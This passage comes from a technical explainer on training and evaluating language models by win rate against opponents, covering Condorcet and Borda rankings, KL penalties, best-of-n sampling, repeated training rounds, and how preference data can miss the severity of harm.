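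This is why no fixed μ always ranks the Condorcet winner first, as Chen and colleagues proved. If there are at least three responses and μ gives each a nonzero probability, we can choose any one as the response that B beats unanimously, then make A's majority over B narrow enough that B has the higher win rate against μ. The same kind of table shows that no fixed μ always reproduces a transitive majority order, since that order starts with the Condorcet winner.

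A developer who can choose μ after seeing the preferences can do better. Chen and colleagues show that for any table with a Condorcet winner, some μ ranks that winner first. Such a μ makes the Condorcet winner the opponent in nearly every comparison. The winner then scores about 1/2, because it mostly faces itself, while every other response scores less, because it mostly faces a response that beats it. If the Condorcet winner gets at least 1/2 + δ against each rival, any μ that gives it a probability above 1 − 2δ will rank it first. This threshold is 80% for majorities of 60%, and 98% for majorities of 51%.

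A similar construction works when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the three responses in Condorcet's cycle each beat a fourth response by majority. If μ draws each of the three with equal probability, they score 1/2 each and the fourth scores less. In general, there is some μ under which every member of the Smith set scores higher than every response outside it.

Chen and colleagues argue that such distributions are realistic, since well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often. This seems like a sound reason to prefer good opponents to bad ones, but it is a weak guarantee, because a developer who knew which response to draw 80% of the time would already know the Condorcet winner and wouldn't need win rate to find it. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from comparisons first, and leave the method to future work.

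For some transitive tables, the choice of μ can move the best response to any position except last. Suppose that, of five responses, response 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.51, and among the other four the lower-numbered response wins with probability 0.99. If nearly all opponents are response 5, then responses 2, 3 and 4 score about 0.99, and response 1 comes fourth with about 0.51. Response 1 comes third if nearly all opponents are response 4, and second if nearly all are response 3. It can't come last, because a Condorcet winner always scores above 1/2 and the average score under μ is exactly 1/2, so some other response must score lower.

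For other transitive tables, no μ recovers the full order. Here is one where majorities rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| **2** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| **3** | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **4** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Response 2 beats responses 3 and 4 more often than response 1 does, so response 1 scores higher than response 2 only if responses 3 and 4 together make up less than a third of the opponents. But response 4 does better than response 3 against responses 1 and 2, so response 3 scores higher than response 4 only if responses 3 and 4 make up more than half. No mix of opponents can therefore rank response 1 above response 2 and response 3 above response 4. A developer who only cares about the top response can ignore this problem. It matters more when a substantial KL penalty keeps the policy giving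 several responses.

### When the opponents don't matter

If the table is strongly transitive, every μ gives the same order, apart from ties. The earlier argument for the Condorcet winner extends to any pair of responses, because the higher-ranked one does at least as well against every possible opponent, and therefore on average. Every Bradley–Terry table is strongly transitive, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of opponents doesn't change which response wins.

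Zhang and Ranganath prove a related result for objectives without a KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same policy is optimal for every opponent distribution and every strictly increasing function Ψ, and it has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. This is because the response with the highest reward has the highest preference probability against each opponent, and applying an increasing function preserves that order.

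With a penalty, μ still affects how strongly the policy favors the better response. Suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0. Against opponents with a reward of 0, they win 73% and 50% of the time, so at τ = 0.1 the policy multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10. Against much worse opponents, with a reward of −5, both win more than 99% of the time, and the policy multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Opponents much better than both responses cause the same problem, because both then nearly always lose.

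Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Bradley–Terry preferences with a few good responses and a long tail of much worse ones. If the good responses are far enough apart in quality, moving the opponent distribution μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the score gaps between them, so the policy concentrates more on the best. Better opponents therefore strengthen the training signal that separates good responses, but make the policy's output somewhat less diverse. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF does not depend on the choice of opponents in this way.

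It is unclear how often real preferences are strongly transitive. For their simulations, Chen and colleagues built tables of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked a random attribute and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. They used 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles. These two groups leave out tables that are transitive but not strongly so, like the medicine example. Comparing different pairs on different attributes is also an artificial way to produce disagreement.

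### Which opponents developers use

Theoretical work most often uses the starting model as the opponent. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) mostly study win rate against the model that generates the candidate responses. They note that benchmarks like AlpacaEval instead use a strong model such as GPT-4, and they extend their results to other opponents that are close enough to the starting model.

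Training and testing can favor different responses if they use different opponents. Suppose the starting model refuses the medical question 30% of the time, while the benchmark's opponent never refuses. Training against the starting model favors the cautious answer by 0.05 in win rate, but the direct answer would have a win rate 0.1 higher on the benchmark.

Some developers use a single reference answer for each prompt, which puts all of μ on one response. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes training a policy to maximize its probability of beating a ground-truth answer. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes training a small general-purpose model by rewarding a response if a reward model judges it better than a reference answer. In the medicine example, the direct answer wins if the reference answer is direct or cautious, and the cautious answer wins if the reference answer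 is a refusal.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training models to respond with empathy, compares two rewards from the reward model WorldPM, its raw score and its predicted probability that the response beats a highly rated answer from the preference data. The probability worked better, but this is probably weak evidence about the effect of the choice of opponent. If the probability comes from the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a fixed opponent can't change the order of the responses. It only compresses very high and very low scores, which fits the paper's explanation that the reference answer discourages the policy from chasing extreme scores.

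With logged preference data, the opponent μ is the mixture of sources that produced the responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explicitly offers the option of using the distribution behind the second response in each logged pair as the opponent. In HelpSteer3-Preference, that would be a mixture of many models. Adding a weak model to the pool changes the objective even if the new labels are perfectly accurate. Adding near-duplicates also changes it, because extra copies of a response raise its share of μ.

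Many recent reinforcement-learning methods instead draw opponents from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one attempt at random and compares the rest with it. A baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares every pair of attempts and uses each attempt's win rate as its reward. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that, for single-step tasks, the expected update from such comparisons follows the gradient of win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. μ therefore changes after every update, so in the medicine example, training could favor the cautious answer while refusals are common and the direct answer once refusals are rare.

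*RankBuffer* (2026) combines old and new opponents. For each prompt, it keeps a ranked list of responses that a judge has already assessed. The judge first places each new attempt between two responses on the list, then compares it with other new attempts that fall between the same two. The list expands as the policy improves, so some opponents stay close to the policy's current level without the judge having to compare every pair.

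### How much the opponent changes model rankings

The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which ranked 20 models by win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts. Each model served in turn as the opponent, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their position between any two rankings.

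These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because when two closely matched models swap places, both count as changes. Xu and colleagues also found no majority cycles between models when they showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders. The results departed from the Bradley–Terry model in milder ways. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so both should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%.

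The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes on pairs of responses. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's than comparing each model with AlpacaEval's usual opponent did. With an adjustment for response length, the Kendall correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

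Rankings of models can depend on the opponent even if preferences on every prompt follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose model A always earns a reward of 0, while model B earns 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest. Against a weak opponent that always earns −3, A wins 95% of the time and B wins 75%. Against a strong opponent that always earns 3, A wins 5% of the time and B wins 25%. The invariance results don't rule this out because they hold for each prompt separately. The choice of opponent could also matter for training, because a network that can't give the best response to every prompt has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

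*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 22 models, 750 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 and five judges. The test compared the model ranking obtained with each opponent to the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when each judge compared every pair of models.

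Much of this seems to come from uninformative comparisons. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts help little in ranking the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a 55–45 difference between two models takes 617 prompts on which their results against the opponent differ. With o3 as the opponent, that requires about 1,372 prompts in total, but the benchmark has only 750. The study is therefore strong evidence that the opponent affects how reliable a ranking is, but weaker evidence that two opponents would still produce different rankings with unlimited data.

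### How much the opponent changes a trained policy

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the opponents while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan travel. The model made eight attempts at each request. In one version, a judge compared seven of the attempts with the eighth, which the model produced by always choosing the most probable next token. In another, the judge compared every pair of attempts. Both versions based each attempt's reward on its rank among the eight. Against fixed answers from stronger models, the first version's model won 27.8% of comparisons and the second's won 32.9%, up from 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

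Nearly all of the five-point difference comes from one of the five types of request, finding nearby places, where the win rates were 41.3% and 66.3%. The two versions averaged 24.4% and 24.5% on the other four. The all-pairs version also used 28 comparisons per group instead of seven, which made its rewards more precise. The experiment can't separate the effect of this added precision from the effect of using different opponents.

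Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, came closer to an even comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and rewarded each response for the number of opponents it beat. The opponents were either the other seven responses from the current policy or eight responses from a fixed reference policy. They then tested the model against answers from a version of GPT-4.

| Reward model and opponents in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
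|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, current policy | 36.4% | 8.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, fixed policy | 35.8% | 9.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, current policy | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, fixed policy | 39.4% | 11.0% |

The fixed opponents did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that fixed opponents make training more stable, because opponents drawn from the current policy improve during training, which can lower the reward for an unchanged response. Their training algorithm weakens this argument, because it subtracts the group's average reward, so an equal fall for every response has no effect. Stronger opponents matter only if they change the responses' rewards relative to each other, and under strong transitivity the order of the responses wouldn't change.

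## What happens when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weakened

The choice of opponents determines which response has the highest Borda score, and the penalty weight τ determines how often the policy gives that response. Without a penalty, the objective is just the win rate, Σ_y π(y) S(y), which is linear in the policy. Moving probability m from y′ to y changes the win rate by m · (S(y) − S(y′)), so if y has the higher score, each unit of probability moved adds the same amount, however much has already moved. If a single response has the highest score, the only optimal policy therefore gives it every time, even if its lead is 0.001.

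The KL penalty prevents this because it rises more steeply as more probability moves from y′ to y. Per unit of probability moved, the penalty increases by τ times the difference between their log-ratios, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)), which grows without limit as y′ becomes rare. The policy stops moving when this rate equals the gap in score between y and y′, which is another way to derive the exponential solution.

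The table shows the missed-dose example with uniform μ and π_ref. KL divergence is in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms.

| τ | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.7% | 27.0% | 0.520 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 33.1% | 64.6% | 2.3% | 0.604 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 20.8% | 79.1% | 0.1% | 0.619 | 0.58 |
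| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0.633 | 1.09 |

Most of the improvement comes from eliminating refusals, which are largely gone by τ = 0.1. Reducing τ further to 0.01 adds only 3 points of win rate, and does so by removing the answer that 60% of annotators rank first.

### A divided population and a nearly deterministic policy

A policy that answered in proportion to annotators' first choices would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its win rate would be 0.593, only 4 points below the maximum. The win-rate objective has no term that rewards matching these proportions, so only the penalty can produce a policy close to them.

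RLHF and DPO concentrate the policy even more at the same τ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that if a share P of people prefers the first of two responses, the optimal policy's odds of giving that response are the reference policy's odds times (P/(1 − P))^(1/τ). With an 80–20 split, a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The paper puts typical values of τ between 0.01 and 0.1.

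If μ is uniform, optimizing win rate instead multiplies the odds by exp((P − 1/2)/τ). At τ = 0.1, the policy gives the majority's choice 95% of the time for an 80–20 split and 73% for a 60–40 split. RLHF would match the population's proportions exactly at τ = 1. Win rate comes close at τ = 0.25, with 77% for an 80–20 split and 60% for a 60–40 split. At τ = 0.01, the win-rate policy gives the majority's choice more than 99.99% of the time in both cases.

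Whether a model should reproduce a split in raters' preferences depends on what caused the split. Reproducing it seems reasonable for a question about how to reduce inequality, one of Slocum and colleagues' examples. But they also note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, exaggerating the majority's preference helps filter out noise.

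A strong penalty doesn't guarantee diversity either, because it preserves the starting model's proportions, not the population's. If π_ref gives one of two responses 99% of the time and people are evenly split between them, both responses have the same score and the policy stays at 99–1 for every τ. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version of this *preference collapse* and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Replacing KL with other common divergences doesn't remove the problem.

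Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy that splits the penalty in two. KL divergence is the *cross-entropy* of the policy relative to π_ref (how improbable π_ref finds the policy's responses, on average) minus the policy's own *entropy* (how spread out its responses are). Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight. With weight τ on cross-entropy and ω on entropy, the win-rate version of their solution is

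π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/ω) · exp(S(y)/ω).

Raising ω above τ makes the policy more varied. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on HH-RLHF and asked it for short stories about a doctor. A DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. Sampling from it at a higher temperature, which makes each token more random, added variety but also many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with ω/τ = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

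But quality still falls when ω is large, and the best results came well short of proportional representation. This may be partly because the method evens out the starting model's probabilities even where people have no preference. With ω/τ = 2, if π_ref gives one of two equally good responses 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 25% of the time. Rare bad responses also become more common unless their scores are low enough to offset this effect.

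### Win rate as a function of divergence

Each value of τ gives one optimal policy, with its own win rate and KL divergence. Plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. No policy can lie above this curve, because it would then have a higher penalized objective than the optimal policy with the same divergence.

The slope of the curve of win rate against divergence is τ at each point, because at the optimal policy a small increase in divergence raises the win rate by τ per nat. The curve therefore flattens as τ falls. In the medicine example, the first 0.36 nats raise the win rate by 0.104, while the next 0.73 nats raise it by 0.030.

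The curve has a simple form when opponents are sampled from π_ref, the response with the higher scalar reward always wins, and the rewards of π_ref's responses are continuously distributed, so ties have probability zero. A response's win rate is then its quantile u among π_ref's responses ranked by reward, which Balashankar and colleagues call its calibrated reward.

Since π_ref's own quantiles are uniform, we can describe a policy by its density q(u) over quantiles. Its win rate is the average of u, and the penalized optimum is

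q(u) = exp(u/τ) / (τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)).

The optimized policy's win rate is 1/(1 − exp(−1/τ)) − τ, which approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. Its divergence from the reference policy then grows without limit, because a policy that starts with its probability spread thinly can always become more selective. In the medicine example, by contrast, the divergence can't exceed log 3.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest reward. The returned response has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its quantile has density n·u^(n−1).

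This is also the solution to a penalized objective. If the score of a response is the logarithm of its quantile, log u, the exponential solution is

q(u) ∝ exp(log u / τ) = u^(1/τ).

This matches best-of-n when τ = 1/(n − 1). Drawing four responses corresponds to τ = 1/3, and drawing more to a weaker penalty. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the match is exact only when the reward is, as here, a constant plus a positive multiple of the log quantile.

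Best-of-n isn't quite optimal for win rate, because win rate uses u rather than log u. Its win rate is n/(n + 1) and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The last column below gives the KL divergence of the optimal policy with the same win rate.

| n | Win rate | Divergence of best-of-n | Lowest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
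| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.175 | 3.174 |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) calls best-of-n Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher win rate without more divergence from the reference policy. That is slightly too strong for small n, but the gap hardly matters in practice. For n = 4, best-of-n diverges about 0.02 nats more than its win rate requires, and the best policy with the same divergence would have a win rate only 0.004 higher.

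Randomizing n can close most of the gap between best-of-n sampling and the optimal policy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw n from a Poisson distribution, add 1 to ensure at least one response, and return the best. This method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum at every win rate. Redrawing n whenever it is zero, instead of adding 1, makes the match exact. If the Poisson distribution has mean 1/τ, averaging n·u^(n−1) over n gives the optimal density, which is proportional to exp(u/τ). A win rate of 0.8 then takes about 4.8 draws on average, compared with 4 when n is fixed.

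The main drawback of best-of-n is that every answer takes n draws. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, and Gui and colleagues, in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models*, each train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that it needs only one draw. In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with n = 8, *BoNBoN Alignment* reports a high win rate with little change in response length, which other training methods tended to change more.

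### The correction for repeated responses

The formulas for best-of-n assume that no response is sampled twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that for discrete responses, n/(n + 1) for the win rate and log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence are only upper bounds. Earlier papers had often treated the divergence formula as exact.

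The paper's simplest example has two responses, one good and one bad, and π_ref gives each half the time. Best-of-4 gives the good one unless all four draws are bad, so 15 times in 16. Its win rate is 0.719, not the 0.8 the standard formula gives, because it often ties with an identical response. Its divergence from π_ref is 0.459, not the formula's 0.636. As n grows, the win rate never exceeds 0.75 and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, while the divergence formula grows without limit.

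The error is small if repeats are unlikely. If every response has probability at most δ under π_ref, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win rate by at most (n − 1)δ/2. δ is usually small for long answers, but often not for short factual ones. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already far off at n = 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

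They propose an estimate that uses ε, the probability that π_ref gives the returned response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

In the two-response example with n = 4, the new estimate of the divergence is 0.499, much closer to the true value of 0.459 than the old formula's estimate. The new estimate is never higher than the old one, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it is never below the true divergence. Published trade-off curves that used the old formula but measured the win rate directly therefore understate how good best-of-n is.

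Repeats also make the match with the log-quantile objective inexact. Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate that with d equally likely responses and n = 4, the KL divergence between the two policies is about 1/(4d²), which is already negligible for d = 100.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

The analysis so far uses the same reward to select the response and to judge the comparison. In practice, a learned reward model selects the response, and people judge the comparison. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

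Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error, ε, by how often it misjudges which of two responses from π_ref is better. Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under π_ref, so it can also make mistakes at most n times as common. They prove that it falls short of any target policy π* by at most a constant times the sum of

- n · ε · log(1/ε), for responses that the reward model overrates, and
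- the total probability that π* gives to responses in excess of M times what π_ref gives them, where M = n/log(1/ε), for good responses that n draws may fail to find.

Raising n increases the first term and reduces the second. If the developer chooses n well, no other way of selecting from samples of π_ref can in general do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

This partly reverses an earlier finding that best-of-n is suboptimal when the goal is the highest average reward. The earlier argument relied on a few rare responses with very large rewards, which can dominate an average but have little effect on win rate. The new result makes best-of-n look better only because it assumes the size of a win doesn't matter.

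Sriraman and Block still find that a large n does harm. If the reward model ranks 1% of pairs wrongly, the first term guarantees nothing by n = 100. They propose drawing many responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M as ranked by the reward model. Drawing more responses then doesn't increase the effect of the reward model's errors, but the developer has to choose M well, which is about as hard as choosing n. The method also needs more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same win rate. With a perfect reward model and continuous rewards, its win rate is 1 − 1/(2M) and its divergence is log M, so it needs 0.92 nats to reach a win rate of 0.8, while best-of-4 needs 0.64.

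Khalaf and colleagues instead look for the best n directly. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the developer can search for the single peak. The search still requires reliable judgments of the true reward for some examples, in addition to the reward model's scores.

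### Better opponents can have the same effect as a weaker penalty

Only the ratio of score gaps to τ matters, so when stronger opponents widen the gaps between good responses, the effect is the same as lowering τ. Suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0, and eight poor ones have rewards of −5. With uniform opponents, the two good responses differ by only 0.050 in Borda score. If they each supply 45% of the opponents, the gap rises to 0.208. At τ = 0.1, the policy then multiplies the better response's odds over the other by 8.0 instead of 1.6. Cutting τ to 0.024 with uniform opponents would have the same effect.

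Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this. In a strongly transitive table with opponents ranked from best to worst, suppose y is a better response than y′. Suppose also that, for every m, y's average advantage over y′ against the top m opponents is at least as large as its average advantage against all opponents. If the developer then changes μ so that higher-ranked responses gain at least as much probability as lower-ranked ones, the gap between y and y′ widens.

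Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the condition holds for any two good responses if the rewards of all good responses differ from one another by at least 8(H/K + e^(−δ)). Here H is the number of good responses out of K, and every other response has a reward at least δ lower than every good one. With five good responses out of 1,000 and δ = 5, the required gap is only 0.09, or a 52–48 preference. So developers who switch to stronger opponents may need to raise τ to keep the same diversity.

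### Repeated rounds of training

Many developers train in rounds and use the latest model to generate the next round's data. They may also replace the reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and α. In each round, a share λ of opponents comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with π_t.

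With fixed opponents and α = 1, the log-odds between two responses change by the same amount in every round, so ten rounds at τ = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at τ = 0.01. If α is below 1, the policy converges to the one that a single round with weight τ(1 − α) would give, so α = 0.9 eventually weakens the penalty tenfold.

Updating the opponents as well can change the winner. The table shows the medicine example at τ = 0.1 and α = 1, starting from a uniform policy.

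| Round | Fixed uniform opponents: A | B | Opponents from current policy: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 65% | 33% | 65% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With refreshed opponents, A takes over once refusals are rare. Both versions end with almost no diversity, but on different answers.

For any strongly transitive table in which each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent, Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the policy converges to the top response, and its entropy falls in every round after some point. For the same tables with α below 1, they prove that the policy keeps some diversity but gets arbitrarily close to always giving the top response as the updates become more aggressive.

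Majority cycles cause a different problem. If the policy starts to favor x, more opponents are x, so the response that beats x gains, and then the one that beats that. For a three-way cycle with majorities of 1/2 + a and uniform starting policies, Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is unstable and the training oscillates if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

In Condorcet's cycle, each majority is two thirds, so a = 1/6. If all opponents come from the current policy and the reference stays fixed, the oscillation starts when τ is below 0.096. With α = 0.9, it starts when τ is below 0.22. With α = 1, it occurs at every τ unless λ = 0. When the policy oscillates, the response it favors depends on when the developer stops training.

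They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point and for any preferences:

α + λN/(2τ) < 1,

where N is the spectral norm of the table after subtracting 1/2 from every entry. N is large whenever preferences are lopsided, even if there is no cycle. It is 0.29 for Condorcet's cycle but 0.52 for the medicine example, which would need τ above 0.26 with λ = 1 and α = 0. This shows the cost of playing it safe. After one round against uniform opponents at τ = 0.26, the policy still refuses 14% of the time, although everyone prefers the cautious answer to a refusal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller τ may also work.

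To test these results, Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds on each of the tables they had built from HelpSteer. On average, raising either α or λ/τ made the oscillations larger in the tables with cycles and pushed entropy towards zero in the strongly transitive ones. They then took one table of each kind and replaced its exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated labels per pair. They repeated this 50 times and found the same patterns.

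The paper reports lasting oscillation for one cyclic table at α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4. By its own formula, a three-way cycle with that table's 73% majorities would be stable at those settings but unstable at λ/τ = 4.0, so the 0.4 may be a misprint. The paper also warns that drawing more opponents from the current policy speeds up the loss of diversity, but in the runs that varied λ separately, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy. The evidence against a high α and a small τ is therefore stronger than the evidence against drawing more opponents from the current policy. All of these runs apply the exact solution to small tables rather than training a language model.

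Keeping the original reference also has a drawback, because real training has to reach the optimum in small steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training still drives that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, because good but suboptimal responses can gain probability faster. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best average reward then grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Penalizing departure from the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final policy is too weak to keep the best response from losing probability along the way.

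Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy, which is α = 1 in Chen and colleagues' notation. Each round makes a small improvement, and together the rounds reach the optimum. Huang and colleagues want the policy to converge to the top response, which Chen and colleagues consider a failure. The Borda score is a fixed reward when the opponents are fixed, so the argument for resets also applies to win rate against them. It doesn't cover opponents that change with the policy, where α = 1 makes any three-way cycle of this kind unstable.

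## Insensitivity to strength of preference and severity of harm

A weaker penalty lets the policy shift further toward responses with high Borda scores, which helps only if a higher score means a better response. The score depends on how often people prefer a response, not on how strongly they prefer it or how badly it harms those who don't.

### Mild and severe harm can produce the same data

In the missed-dose example, suppose the direct answer (A) is slightly worse than the alternatives for the 40% group. Or suppose people in this group have a condition that makes a double dose dangerous. The table gives utilities for both cases.

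| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% group | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 40% group, mild case | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 40% group, severe case | −100 | 6 | 5 |
| **Average, mild case** | 7.6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average, severe case** | −34 | 6 | 2 |

Each person ranks the responses the same way in both cases. If people always choose the response they rank higher, the preference probabilities are also the same in both cases, and so is the trained policy.

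Suppose that refusals make up 10% of the opponents, and A and B split the rest evenly. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, the policy gives A 61% of the time, B 37% and C 2%. Training raises the win rate from 43% to 53% in both cases, but average utility rises from 5.2 to 6.9 in the mild case and falls from −8.7 to −18.4 in the severe case.

With uniform opponents, B has the highest score in both cases, but it has the highest average utility only in the severe case. Changing μ or Ψ can't fix this, because any method that uses only preference probabilities must treat the two cases alike.

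Real choices are noisy, and people make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so preference probabilities carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and picks the response they value more with probability σ(η · gap), where the gap is the difference between that annotator's utilities for the two responses.

| Choice sharpness η, per point of utility | P(A ≻ B), mild case | P(A ≻ B), severe case |
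|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 36% |
| 1 | 64% | 59% |
| No mistakes | 60% | 60% |

The less reliable annotators convey more about strength of preference. At η = 0.1, A loses its majority in the severe case. But the logistic function soon levels off, so even at η = 0.1, lowering A's utility for the 40% group from −100 to −1,000 would barely change A's win rate.

### The Borda score averages percentiles

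An identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove shows what the score measures instead of average utility. For a person in context z, let F_z(t) be the probability that a random opponent has utility below t, plus half the probability that its utility is exactly t. This is the percentile of t among the opponents, by that person's own standards. Then

S(y) = E_z[F_z(u(y, z))].

The proof swaps the order of two averages. For one person, averaging over opponents gives the share of opponents that y beats, which is y's percentile for that person. Averaging these percentiles over people gives the Borda score. The paper states the identity for uniform μ, but the same argument works for any μ.

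With uniform opponents in the missed-dose example, A is at percentile 5/6 for the 60% group and 1/6 for the 40% group, so its score is 0.6 · 5/6 + 0.4 · 1/6 = 0.567, as before. The percentile of 1/6 is the same whether A's utility for the 40% group is 4 or −100.

Average utility is E_z[u(y, z)], so the Borda score differs from it only in converting utilities to percentiles. If everyone's utilities for the opponents were spread evenly over the same range, the conversion would only rescale them, and the Borda score would rank responses by average utility. If each person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the conversion compresses the extremes. A response that moves from the mean to two standard deviations above it gains 48 percentile points, while moving up another two gains only 2.

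Noise is part of z in the identity. It can easily reverse a weak preference but rarely reverses a strong one, so the score contains some information about preference strength.

### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

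Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 9.2, but only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it. If these are the only two responses and the opponent is drawn uniformly from them, the Borda scores are 0.35 for mentioning the grant and 0.65 for leaving it out. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, the policy leaves it out 95% of the time.

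Majority rule would make the same choice, so the problem isn't specific to Borda. In this example, the best remedy is probably for the chatbot to ask about the student's finances. Once the answer is in the prompt, income is no longer hidden context, and the model can learn to respond to students based on their income.

### When the Borda score agrees with average utility

The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response's utility and when any advantage in average utility, however small, makes a response more likely to win a comparison. The second condition is mild, and both normal and uniform noise satisfy it.

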